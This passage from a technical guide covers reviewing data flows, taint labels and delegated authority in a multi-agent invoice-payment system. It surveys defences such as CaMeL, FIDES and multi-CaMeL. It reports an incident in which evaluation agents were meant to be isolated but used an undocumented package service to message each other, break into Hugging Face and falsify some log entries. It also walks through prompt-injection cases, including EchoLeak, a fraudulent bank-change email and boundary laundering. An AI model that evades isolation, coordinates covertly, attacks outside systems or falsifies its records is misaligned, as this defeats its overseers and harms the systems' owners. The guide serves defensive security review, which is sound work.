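| Messages between agents | The checking agent sends a comment straight to the payment agent | Can any two agents communicate without the orchestrator, directly or through something they share? |
| Tool descriptions | The search firm rewrites the text that explains to agents how to use its tool | Who wrote this text, and who can change it after approval? |
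| Error messages | A rejected payment returns free text that includes the account number | What does each tool return when it fails, and who receives it? |
| Telemetry, meaning data that software sends about its own operation | A monitoring company receives the text of whole invoices | Which outside services receive logs, crash reports or usage data? |
| Calls routed through a vendor's servers | The diagram has the model inside the company, but the vendor runs it | On whose computers does this component run, and what do they keep? |
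| Sub-agents created during a run | The checking agent creates a helper to search under other company names | Can an agent start another one, and what data and permissions does the new agent get? |

These questions are worth asking even when the builders are competent. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three threat-modelling methods to the email system and then surveyed seven members of its development team. One said of data leaking through cloud interfaces, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own."

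All three methods also missed threats from "excessive agency", meaning too much freedom or permission for a model, and from the system's software suppliers. The study covered only one system, and the researchers decided how to match each method's findings to a standard list of threats. Still, a reviewer shouldn't assume that a completed threat model covers what the agents can do.

### An undocumented channel at OpenAI

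In July 2026, agents at OpenAI used an undocumented channel on a large scale during an evaluation of how well the company's models could attack software. According to OpenAI's first disclosure, published on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026), the company intended the agents to have network access only to an internal service for installing software packages. The agents used that service to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

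OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, gives the dates. An agent left the first message on May 12, during training. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. But the leaders who responded to a security incident involving the service on July 5 did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the evaluations. By July 8 the agents had created another board. An alert on July 19 prompted an investigation, and the next day investigators linked the agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

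OpenAI also gave access to its records to three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, which both study risks from AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on July 7 to July 13. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

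A diagram of the intended design would have had an arrow from the package service to each agent and no arrows between agents. It would have missed the flows that ran from one agent through the service to another. A reviewer should therefore treat anything two components share as a possible channel between them until someone has tested whether either can leave data there for the other. In the invoice system, if the reading agent could write to the shared notes, a stranger's text could reach the payment agent through them without passing the checks.

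This case is extreme because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards and many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. It doesn't show how often agents in an accounts department would do anything similar. The delay after the first sighting is a more ordinary problem. Someone had seen part of the channel in May, more than a month before the July attack. A reviewer should therefore also ask what happens when an employee notices a flow that isn't on the map, and who has to decide whether to block it.

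### Diagrams drafted by an AI agent

The builders may have used an AI agent to draft the map. *A-SAW* (Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider, 2026) tests such a workflow at a large industrial software company. An agent drafts architecture documents, including diagrams, from an existing model of the company's systems, a catalogue of component names and templates. A person must review each draft before the company accepts it.

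The researchers compared 45 documents. People had written 19 of them before the new tools arrived and 13 while the company was partly using the tools. The agent produced the other 13 by recreating existing documents from their original inputs, and the researchers scored these before anyone had corrected them. They also had 13 architects and engineers each spend about half an hour generating and reviewing a document, and then interviewed them.

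The agent's documents scored 89% on average, against 58% for documents written before the new tools. Some of the improvement came from better templates and richer source material. Traceability was the agent's weakest area at 79%, although the older documents scored only 44%. Klatt and colleagues use "traceability" for links from design decisions to requirements, reasons and implementation. The 79% is a score for documentation, so it does not mean that a reviewer could trace 79% of the data flows in a running system. The score would have been about 85% without the revision-history criterion, because the study assessed first drafts, which have no revision history.

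Four of the 13 participants trusted the diagrams less as they became more detailed. One put their trust at 90 for the overview of a system and its surroundings, but at 60 to 70 for the most detailed level. They explained that the agent has to infer more when the existing documentation is thin. This matters for data-flow maps because they need a lot of detail about individual components.

The errors support their caution. Nine of the 13 found or suspected at least one mistake, and the other four had neither the knowledge of the feature nor the time to check properly. One draft described the wrong component. The agent gave an internal system the symbol for an external one in four of its 13 scored documents. On a data-flow map, that mistake would put a trust boundary in the wrong place.

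The scores deserve some caution. A single language model graded each document once. It came from the same family as the models that wrote the agent's documents, and it could see which documents those were. It graded the quality of the documentation, not whether it matched the running systems, so a document with a high score still needs to be checked against its system. One participant also warned that people may avoid reviewing a document because it looks professional.

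### Comparing the map with the running system

Checking a diagram against real software is an old idea. In *Software Reflexion Models*, Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan observed that engineers' high-level sketches are "almost always inaccurate" compared with the source code, and developed a way to compare the two. They call an interaction that exists in the code but not in the sketch a divergence, and the reverse an absence, according to UBC's *Reflexion graph*.

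The same comparison works for agentic systems, but when a model chooses the next step, the reviewer needs several kinds of evidence, not just source code.

- Configuration files list the connections, memory settings and outside services that the builders have set up. The reviewer should take these from the running system, not from the design folder.
- Tool registries list the tools available to each agent and what each tool can do, such as whether the inbox tool can send email as well as read it.
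- Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, open connections. If the payment agent's key also works on the supplier database, that connection belongs on the map of possible flows. (Credentials are also evidence of authority.)
- Network records contain the connections that took place, including those to companies that nobody listed. They usually give the destination and the amount of data but not the content, and they miss flows within a single machine.
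- Traces add the content and order of the steps, provided that the system recorded them.

The first three mainly show possible flows, while network records and traces show observed ones. It is safest to compare traces with records that the agents can't change. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified some entries.

Suppose the company compares its map with two weeks of network records and traces, covering 300 invoices. The count of data flows leaves out the logs and the agents' standing instructions. The orchestrator and the three agents share one connection to the model vendor, which counts once in each direction.

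| Flow (constructed) | Data | On the map | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox → reading agent | Email and PDF | Yes | Yes |
| Orchestrator → reading agent | Assignment | Yes | Yes |
| Reading agent → orchestrator | Invoice details | Yes | Yes |
| Orchestrator → checking agent | Invoice details | Yes | Yes |
| Supplier database → checking agent | Account on file | Yes | Yes |
| Checking agent → search firm | Supplier's name | Yes | Yes |
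| Search firm → checking agent | Page of text | Yes | Yes |
| Checking agent → shared notes | New note | Yes | Yes |
| Checking agent → orchestrator | Result of the checks | Yes | Yes |
| Orchestrator → payment agent | Instruction to pay | Yes | Yes |
| Payment agent → payment interface | Payment request | Yes | Yes |
| Orchestrator → accounts manager | Summary | Yes | Yes |
| Accounts manager → payment interface | Approval | Yes | Yes |
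| Checking agent → accounts manager | Suspicious invoice | Yes | No |
| Inbox → orchestrator | Sender and subject line | No | Yes |
| Shared notes → checking agent | Earlier notes | No | Yes |
| Payment interface → payment agent | Confirmation or error message | No | Yes |
| Orchestrator and agents → model vendor | Full contexts | No | Yes |
| Model vendor → orchestrator and agents | Model's output | No | Yes |

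The map lists 14 flows and the records contain 18, with 13 in both. So 18 − 13 = 5 recorded flows are missing from the map, and 14 − 13 = 1 mapped flow does not appear in the records. The map covers 13 ÷ 18, or about 72%, of the recorded flows.

The percentage is useful for tracking whether the map improves, but it depends on how the company counts flows. If the company counted the vendor connection separately for the orchestrator and each agent, there would be eight vendor flows instead of two. The records would contain 24 flows, and the same map would cover 54% of them. The percentage also excludes any flow that is missing from both the map and the records. For example, the search firm's tool description might load when the system starts, before recording begins.

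The percentage gives every flow the same weight, so the reviewer still has to look at what is missing. The subject line is probably the most serious omission. According to the map, only the reading agent receives text directly from strangers, but the subject line also goes directly to the orchestrator, which directs the payment agent. The flow to the model vendor is probably necessary, but the company should know that every invoice leaves its systems and what the vendor may keep. The company can either add each undeclared flow to the map, with a purpose and an owner, or block it.

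### A flow that nobody has observed

The referral of suspicious invoices to the accounts manager is the declared flow that never appeared. Perhaps none of the 300 invoices was suspicious, or perhaps some were and the checking agent missed them or had no working connection to the manager. The records alone may not show which, but the reviewer can submit a test invoice with an obviously wrong bank account and see whether it reaches the manager.

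Rare flows are easy to miss. If a flow occurs in 1% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that it never appears in 300 runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For a flow that occurs in 0.1% of runs, the chance is about 74%. At 150 invoices a week, that flow would still occur about once every seven weeks.

Even these figures hold only if future invoices resemble past ones. An attacker would write one that doesn't, and a new model version may handle the same invoice differently. The company should repeat the comparison after a model change, but any flow the permissions allow remains possible. For example, the reading agent can send email, but this ability appears in neither the map nor the two weeks of records, and the reviewer can find it only in the tool registry. If the agent doesn't need to send email, the company can remove that function from the tool.

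## Following untrusted and sensitive data through the system

With the missing arrows added, the map of the invoice system has 19 data flows, most of them harmless on their own. The reviewer must next find the flows that together form a path from a stranger's text to a payment, or from a bank account number to an outside company.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore released the guidance addendum *Securing Agentic AI* in June 2026, after a public consultation. It shares a title with the 2025 threat-modelling paper but is a separate work. The addendum explains how system owners can map an agent's workflow to find the points where an attacker could exploit it. One technique for this is taint tracing. The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore (AmChamSG, 2026) welcomed taint tracing in its response to the consultation but asked for more guidance on it.

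Taint is a label for data that came from an untrusted source or that such a source influenced. Tracing it takes four steps.

1. Mark the sources, meaning every point where data enters from someone the organisation doesn't fully trust. The same method works for sensitive data if the reviewer marks where that data starts.
2. Follow each flow from a marked source through every component and store that receives the data.
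3. Find the sinks the data reaches. A sink is a point where data has an effect that matters, such as a payment, a sent message or a database write.
4. On each path from a source to a sink, find the control that should stop bad data and test it. If there is no control, the builders need to add one.

One of the addendum's use cases is automated client onboarding. In a hypothetical version, a bank's agent reads an applicant's documents, searches the web for the applicant's name and writes a risk summary. A compliance officer reads the summary, and the agent opens the account if the officer approves.

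The documents and the web pages are untrusted sources, and the documents are also sensitive. Text from both enters the agent's context and influences the summary. The sinks are the account opening and the web search, whose queries can carry personal data out of the bank. The compliance officer is a weak control on the path to the new account because the officer reads only a summary that the applicant's own text may have shaped. A stronger control would be ordinary code that checks the applicant's identity number against an official register. The reviewer can test this check with an application whose documents look convincing but whose number isn't in the register.

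### The label rule

A reviewer can trace taint by hand on a small map. Software can also trace it during a run by labeling the data, a technique called information-flow control. Each item gets two labels. As *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) explains them, the confidentiality label specifies who may observe the data, and the integrity label records what sources influenced it.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the rule formally. Let R(x) be the set of parties allowed to read an item x, and W(x) the set of parties who could have contributed to it. If a model's context contains the items x₁ to xₙ, its output y gets these labels:

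R(y) = R(x₁) ∩ R(x₂) ∩ … ∩ R(xₙ)

W(y) = W(x₁) ∪ W(x₂) ∪ … ∪ W(xₙ)

A party may read the output only if it is allowed to read everything in the context, and anyone who contributed to any part of the context counts as a contributor to the output. The simplest version labels data only as "trusted" or "untrusted" and as "public" or "secret". In that version, one untrusted item in the context makes the output untrusted, and one secret item makes it secret.

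Suppose the checking agent's context contains the builders' instructions, the details from Northgate's invoice and a page from the search firm. Its output then has three contributors: the builders, whoever sent the email and the search firm. If the company and its bank may read the account number, but the search firm may read only Northgate's name, then the search firm may not read the output.

Ordinary code checks the labels at each sink. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. An action with consequences may go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced the choice of action or its inputs. Information may go out through a channel only if everyone who can read that channel is in R.

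The rule is conservative because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its context a model used. The checking agent may have ignored the search firm's page, but its output still gets the page's label. The advantage is that the rule still works when a model rephrases the text, so a summary of an untrusted email is labeled untrusted even if it shares no words with the email.

### How labels spread

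In a long run, conservative labels can end up on nearly everything. Suppose 5% of the items an agent might read are untrusted, and each context holds 20 items drawn independently. The chance that all 20 are trusted is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the rule labels about 64% of the outputs untrusted. If a later step reads two of those outputs and 18 new items, the chance that its output is trusted is 0.95¹⁸ × 0.36², or about 5%. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion" and points out that labels are useless once every item carries all of them.

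A more basic problem with the invoice system is that every payment starts with an email from outside, so every payment request is untrusted. A strict policy would block all legitimate payments along with the fraudulent ones.

The builders therefore have to relax the rule somewhere, and each way of doing so has a risk.

- **Restricting the answer.** Costa and colleagues let a policy accept an untrusted answer if it can only be "yes" or "no". One bit can't carry an attacker's instructions, but it can be the wrong bit. If a model answers "do the accounts match?", a false "yes" is all a fraudster needs.
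- **Narrowing the context.** Software can estimate which items influenced an answer and generate it again from those items alone. The new answer gets a less restrictive label, but it may be worse if the estimate left out something important.
- **Trusting authenticated sources.** *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documents could justify looser labels. A signature shows who sent an invoice, not that the invoice is correct, and a criminal may have taken over the supplier's mailbox.
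- **Labelling smaller pieces.** Separate labels for the sender, subject and body of an email restrict less than one label for the whole message. They also give the builders more chances to label something wrongly.

There is no settled method for deciding when it is safe to relax a label. The 2026 survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* lists this as an open problem. The reviewer should ask for a list of every place where the system relaxes a label, with a reason for each, because attackers will also look for these places.

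### An email that reaches a payment three weeks later

Suppose a fraudster, posing as Northgate, emails the accounts inbox to say that the company has changed banks. The email has no invoice attached, so nothing is paid that day.

| Day | Step (constructed) | Integrity under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reading agent returns the announcement and the new account number as a remark | Untrusted |
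| 1 | The checking agent writes a note: "Northgate has changed banks", with the new number | Untrusted |
| 22 | A genuine Northgate invoice for $3,200 arrives, and its account matches the supplier database | Untrusted, because it came by email |
| 22 | The payment agent reads the shared notes and puts the new account number in the payment request | Untrusted |
| 22 | The payment interface receives the request | A strict policy blocks it |

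Without labels, the money goes to the fraudster. The account comparison passes because the genuine invoice has the genuine account number, and the amount is too low to need a person's approval. This path wouldn't have appeared in the two weeks of records either, because the payment agent never read the notes in that period, although its permissions allow it to.

The system is most likely to lose the label on day 1, when the checking agent writes the note. If the notes record only their author, this one appears to come from a trusted internal component. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent stores an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. The paper's system stores each value with its original label. A later planning step receives only a description of the value, and the system retrieves the label along with the value when it is needed.

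Labels alone would also block the legitimate payment, so the company needs a policy for each part of the request. It could accept the account number only from the supplier database, and the amount from the invoice, subject to the approval rule. An outsider's text could then affect whether and how much the company pays Northgate, but not where the money goes, unless an agent updates the database from emails.

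To test the path, the reviewer can send an email containing a harmless, unique phrase and search every store and context for it. The reviewer can then restart the system, submit a second invoice, and check whether the phrase reaches the payment agent. If it appears there without a label, there is a gap in the labeling.

### Bank details in a search query

The other path leads out of the system through the search tool, which accepts any text. The checking agent's context contains the bank account number from Northgate's invoice. As part of a thorough check, the agent might search for "Northgate Paper" together with the account number. The search firm would then have the number, even though nobody attacked the system and the payment may be correct.

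Under the label rule, only parties who may read everything in the agent's context may read the query. The search firm is not allowed to read the account number, so the policy blocks the query. It would also block a query containing only Northgate's name, because the model would have written it after seeing the account number. A simple fix is for ordinary code to fill in the query with the registered name from the supplier database. The builders could also run the search in a separate step that never receives the account number.

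Restricting permissions wouldn't solve this, because the checking agent needs the search tool, and permission to use a tool doesn't limit what the agent types into it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes the same point about isolated environments, where a program that is allowed to send email can still send sensitive data out in a plausible email.

Data can also leak without appearing in a query. If the system looks up only the suppliers it finds suspicious, the search firm can infer from any query that the company has doubts about that supplier. Costa and colleagues prove a guarantee that covers data moving directly from one place to another, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Blocking those inferences would prevent the agent from doing most useful work.

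An attack can combine the inward and outward paths. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. An outsider could send an email that Copilot would later read alongside internal data, and its text could make Copilot send some of that data out without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers. In label terms, an untrusted source influences an action that sends secret data to someone outside the data's set of readers, so either policy could have stopped the attack.

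### Enforcing the rule outside the model

An agent can't reliably enforce labels on itself, because the text that might mislead it is in its own context. Several designs therefore enforce the labels in ordinary code. The best known are CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025.

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, builds on the programmer Simon Willison's idea of using two models with different privileges. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes how the parts work together. For an invoice, the process would be as follows.

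1. A privileged model reads only the trusted request, such as "pay this invoice if the account matches the one on file", and writes a short program. It never sees the invoice.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it needs the amount or account number, it gives the PDF to a quarantined model that has no tools.
3. The interpreter stores each extracted value with a tag recording its origin and who may read it.
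4. Before every tool call, the interpreter applies a policy to the tags and either makes the call or refuses.

Instructions hidden in the PDF may mislead the quarantined model. They can't add a step to a program that already exists, but they can change the values it uses. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) separates control-flow integrity, which protects the choice and order of actions, from data-flow security, which protects their inputs. Splitting the work between two models provides only control-flow integrity. The program can still run the right steps with a fraudulent account number, so the invoice system also depends on the policy in step 4. *Language-Based Agent Control* notes that CaMeL can run without policies, in which case it makes no data-flow checks. A reviewer who is told that a system "uses CaMeL" should therefore ask which policies are on.

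FIDES, a system from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the model choose one step at a time. If a tool result would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES hides the result in a variable. The model receives the variable's name and can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. It can also query a quarantined model about the variable. Ordinary code checks the labels before each tool call.

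The researchers tested FIDES with the model GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and a set of attacks hidden in the data. Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With policies on, none succeeded against either, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark misjudged. This result depends on correct labels, and the researchers marked as untrusted every type of field that the benchmark's attacks used. A company has to identify such fields without knowing where an attack will come from.

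FIDES completes more tasks than the basic agent under the same policies. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, policies on | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, policies on | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, completion falls from about 84% to 42% when policies are added to the basic agent, and FIDES raises it to about 50%. In banking, the setting closest to the invoice system, the safe design completes roughly half as many tasks as the unprotected one. Costa and colleagues found that most of the failures were intended. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, as paying an invoice does, and the policy forbids this.

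Better models help agents complete more tasks under these policies. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o. Better planning also helps. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents PRUDENTIA, a planner that takes the policies into account when choosing its steps. It completed more tasks than earlier systems enforcing the same policies and relied less on human approval. Needing fewer approvals is important because a company may send every blocked action to a manager with limited time.

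Girrens and Wang's SPA, a stricter design, checks the labels of a whole plan before any step runs and rejects the plan if any step would break a policy. No attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, and 0.2% succeeded on a version in which data persists between requests. But SPA completed far fewer tasks with enforcement turned on: 29.0% instead of 53.0% on AgentDojo, and 35.3% instead of 62.5% on the persistent version. Most of the lost tasks needed an action that depended on outside data.

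### Labels lost between agents

CaMeL protects a single agent, but the invoice system has several. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system can be unprotected even when CaMeL protects each of its agents.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate an attack they call boundary laundering. A user asks an orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent reads the applicant database, where an attacker has left an instruction to email the data to an outside address. That agent and the orchestrator both treat the database text as untrusted and continue with their existing programs. The orchestrator then includes the summary in a message to a third agent that sends notifications. This agent treats messages from the orchestrator as trusted instructions, so its privileged model reads the attacker's text and adds a step that emails the data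 out.

The paper also proves that the weakness is general. It applies to any system in which agents call each other as tools in a hierarchy, provided there are at least two agents, at least one tool returns untrusted data, and an agent can use one tool's result in its next call. In any such system, there is some request for which untrusted data determines another agent's plan, even when every agent is secure on its own.

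Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of data values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data values keep their labels when they pass to the next agent. In the invoice system, the orchestrator could send the payment agent the fixed instruction "pay the attached invoice", with the amount and supplier as separate values. If a reviewer finds whole sentences from an invoice in the payment agent's instructions, the system has the weakness that multi-CaMeL is meant to fix.

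The researchers tested five models on 949 attack cases each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had CaMeL and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. Without any defence, success rates differed widely between models: 36.1% for GPT-4.1, 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero does not mean GPT-5.5 is immune, since attackers who adapt to a particular model have had some success against every leading model tested.

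These tests used no data policies, so they show whether hidden text could change the agents' steps, not whether a false account number could end up in a planned payment.

The drop in task completion again depended on the model. On a separate benchmark of 112 industrial tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest. A company that already accepts the drop from CaMeL would complete only slightly fewer tasks if it also protected the messages between agents.

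For any design of this kind, the reviewer should ask to see:

- the label for each source, and the label that data gets when nobody has assigned one
- the policy for each sink, taken from the running system
- evidence that no tool call can bypass the component that checks labels
- a test in which a label survives storage in memory and a message between agents
- the share of the company's own invoices that the system completes with policies on, and the number it sends to a person

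### Why filters give weaker evidence

A builder may propose a filter, a model that checks incoming text for malicious instructions. Filters are easy to add, block less legitimate work than strict labels, and can be effective. A related defence in the FIDES tests, which has the model discard the tools it won't need before starting, cut successful attacks from 152 to 20.

Such a result is hard for a reviewer to interpret, because a filter that caught 99% of last year's attacks may miss a new one written to evade it. According to Aim Security, the EchoLeak email evaded the filter Microsoft used to detect hidden instructions. A policy in ordinary code returns the same output however persuasive the text is, so the reviewer can examine the code and the labels without predicting the attacker's wording.

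Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, find the same weakness in defences that ask an agent to judge whether it may share private data. If the agent bases that judgement on a conversation that includes the attacker, the attacker can influence it. Their alternative, FLOWSEAL, checks every write and share action outside the agent. It limited leakage to between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items across their tests and completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, against 75.9% for the best of the other defences. This drop in completed tasks is far smaller than SPA's, but FLOWSEAL addresses a different problem, because it protects secrets and doesn't stop untrusted data from influencing actions. It also still uses a model to compare outgoing text with protected records, although that model isn't given the conversation.

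Filters can also miss a false bank account number, because they look for suspicious instructions and the number can come without any. "Please note our new bank details" is a normal sentence in a supplier's email. Whether it is harmful depends on who wrote it, which a filter can't determine from the text alone.

Some newer methods use a model to trace how data influences an agent instead of looking for malicious text. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, which tracks taint through both a model's reasoning and conventional code. NeuroTaint's paper, *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), reports that the tool missed 3 of 40 test cases in which untrusted data affected only which action the agent took. NeuroTaint can therefore help find paths that a reviewer has overlooked, but it can't guarantee that there are no others.

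### What leaks between agents

A company can also miss a leak if it checks only the system's final output. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how much sensitive data appears in the messages between agents and in their shared memory.

The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios, split evenly between healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each contains a store of sensitive fields, typically 29, of which the task needs about three. Experts in each domain decided which fields were necessary. The researchers ran every scenario with a single agent and with a pair of agents, a coordinator that delegates to a worker. They counted a leak whenever an unnecessary field appeared in a channel, whether word for word or paraphrased. They used two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini) and one each from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), Meta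 (Llama 3.3 70B) and Mistral (Mistral Large). The runs produced 4,979 usable traces.

| Channel | Traces with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final output, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Any of the three channels, two agents | 68.9% |

The final output leaked less with two agents than with one, so a company that checked only the output would conclude that adding an agent had improved privacy. In 2,076 of the 4,979 traces (41.7%), an internal channel leaked sensitive data but the final output did not.

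The 41.7% is a share of all traces, including those with no leak, although El Yagoubi and colleagues also describe it as the share of violations that an output check would miss. About 3,430 traces leaked somewhere, and an output check would have passed roughly 60% of them. Neither figure is a share of individual violations, because the researchers recorded only whether each channel leaked, not how many fields it exposed.

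In the half of the scenarios that contained no attack, messages between agents leaked in 69.3% of traces, slightly more than the overall rate, so attackers were not the main cause. The rate varied much more by model, from 28.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% for Mistral Large. All five models tested are now well behind the best available, so these percentages may not apply to current systems. Still, every model leaked more often in messages between agents than in final outputs.

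In a smaller sample of 100 scenarios per model, the study also found that agents put unnecessary sensitive data into their tool calls in 62% to 86% of cases. A reviewer should therefore read the search queries in the invoice system's records before accepting that the search firm receives only names.

Searching those records for exact matches won't be enough. In AgentLeak, 82% of the detected leaks were paraphrases, and unique marker strings accounted for only 8%. The email test has the same weakness, because if the checking agent rewrites the email before saving a note, the note may repeat the false claim without the unique phrase. The reviewer should also search for the claim itself, or for a value that the agents must copy exactly, such as an account number.

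### When internal sharing is a violation

The AgentLeak figures depend on counting unnecessary sharing between two agents as a leak, even if no outsider sees the data. El Yagoubi and colleagues base this on data minimisation, the principle in privacy law that an organisation should use only the personal data a task requires. They argue that internal messages end up in logs and data stores, where an attacker or an infrastructure provider might read them.

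That is a reasonable standard for privacy, but it is broader than confidentiality, which is about who can see the data. If two agents run under the same account on the same servers, passing a record from one to the other may give nobody new access. In the invoice system, the reading agent has to pass the bank account number to the checking agent for comparison. The model vendor already received the number in the reading agent's context, so it learns nothing new when the number appears in the checking agent's context.

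The answer changes when the receiving agent has a tool that the sender lacks. The checking agent can query the search firm and the reading agent can't, so giving the checking agent the account number creates a new way for the number to leave the system. The answer also changes if the number enters the shared notes, where it remains long after the payment and is available to every agent that reads them. For each internal flow of sensitive data, the reviewer should check whether the recipient needs the data, who else can read it there, and which sinks it can now reach.

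Blocking all unnecessary sharing can also reduce task completion. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested this in 120 scenarios by removing unnecessary fields from internal messages and memory. Internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, but task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents lost data they needed to share. The invoice system could avoid much of that drop in task completion by deciding field by field what each step receives. The checking agent would receive the account number for the comparison, while a separate search step would receive only the supplier's name.

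## Tracing who authorised an action

A payment can be wrong even when all the data in the request is correct, because nobody with the right to order it did so. After following the data, the reviewer therefore traces the authority for the action back to a person.

In a hypothetical example, the invoice system pays $6,200 to a printing firm called Calder Print. The reviewer asks five questions about the payment.

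1. Credential: which key or token did the payment interface accept?
2. Agent: which component held that credential at the time?
3. Grant: who gave the agent the credential, with what limits and until when?
4. Task: which invoice was the agent working on, and what started the run?
5. Approval: if the payment needed a person's approval, who gave it, and for what exactly?

The answers here should lead to two people. The finance director signed a standing grant that lets the payment agent pay invoices, and the accounts manager approved this invoice, which needed approval because it was above $5,000. Calder Print's email started the run but did not authorise anything, which is easy to forget when a diagram begins with "invoice arrives".

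### Shared accounts and the three alternatives

Companies often give software a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. If the orchestrator and all three agents share one, the trace shows the shared credential but not which of them used it. The reviewer could compare the time of the payment with the agents' own logs, but this gives only a likely answer, and it fails when two components call the interface at the same moment. The company also can't withdraw the credential from one agent without stopping the orchestrator and the other two agents.

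In the three better-defined arrangements, an agent borrows a user's credential, has its own identity, or carries a token that contains the names of both the user and the agent.

| Arrangement | Name in the payment log (constructed) | What a reviewer can prove | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | "svc-finance" | Some component made the payment | Which component, and for whom |
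| Borrowed credential | "Accounts manager" | Someone or something used the manager's credential | Whether the manager or an agent acted |
| Own identity | "Payment agent" | This agent made the payment | For whom, unless a recorded grant answers that |
| Token naming both | "Accounts manager, through payment agent" | This agent acted under authority from the manager | Whether the manager understood the request, and whether bad data misled the agent |

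Borrowing the manager's access is convenient but may be the worst choice for a payment. The Japanese @IT article *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊* reports that NIST warned in an August 2026 blog post that borrowing obscures who carried out an operation, which creates legal problems in financial transactions. The agent also receives all the manager's permissions, including those unrelated to invoices.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity with its own keys. They also recommend that the organisation keep a registry of approved agents and regularly compare it with the agents that are running. Other systems should refuse any agent that isn't in the registry. In the invoice system, that would stop a helper that the checking agent had created without approval.

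For payments up to $5,000, recording the agent's own identity can be enough to show who authorised the payment, because the finance director's standing grant covers all of them and no user is present. Above that limit, the authority depends on a particular person's decision, so the payment log should name both the agent and that person.

### How a token comes to contain two names

A token is a short piece of signed data that a program presents in place of a password. Many tokens come from OAuth 2.0, a framework from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. OAuth lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. For example, someone might let a travel app read their calendar but not their email.

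Builders can pass authority from one program to another with OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an extension the IETF published in 2020 as RFC 8693. For the Calder Print payment, it could work as follows.

1. The accounts manager signs in to the approval page. The authorisation server, which issues the company's tokens, gives the page a token with the manager as its subject.
2. The payment agent proves its identity with its own private key and gets a token for itself.
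3. Ordinary code sends both tokens to the authorisation server and asks for a new one that works only at the payment interface.
4. The server checks whether this agent may act for this manager. If so, it issues a token with the manager as subject, the payment agent as actor, a narrow permission and an expiry time ten minutes away.
5. The payment agent presents the new token. The interface checks the signature, the permission and the expiry time, and logs both names with the token's identifier.

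The manager's original token never enters a model's context, and the payment agent can't use the new one to read the manager's email.

A system that uses token exchange can still lose the agent's name, because RFC 8693 also allows impersonation, in which the new token identifies only the user. The reviewer should therefore decode a token from a real payment to check whether it names the agent. If the orchestrator passes its authority on to the payment agent, the token can list the orchestrator as an earlier actor. But under the standard, earlier actors are for information only, and the payment interface must not use them to decide whether to allow the payment.

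According to @IT, NIST's August post lists several mechanisms that could strengthen this arrangement. DPoP makes a stolen token harder to use by tying it to a key that the thief doesn't have. Rich Authorization Requests can make the permission as narrow as "one payment of $6,200 to the account ending 4417". Transaction Tokens carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of calls.

### The state of the standards in late 2026

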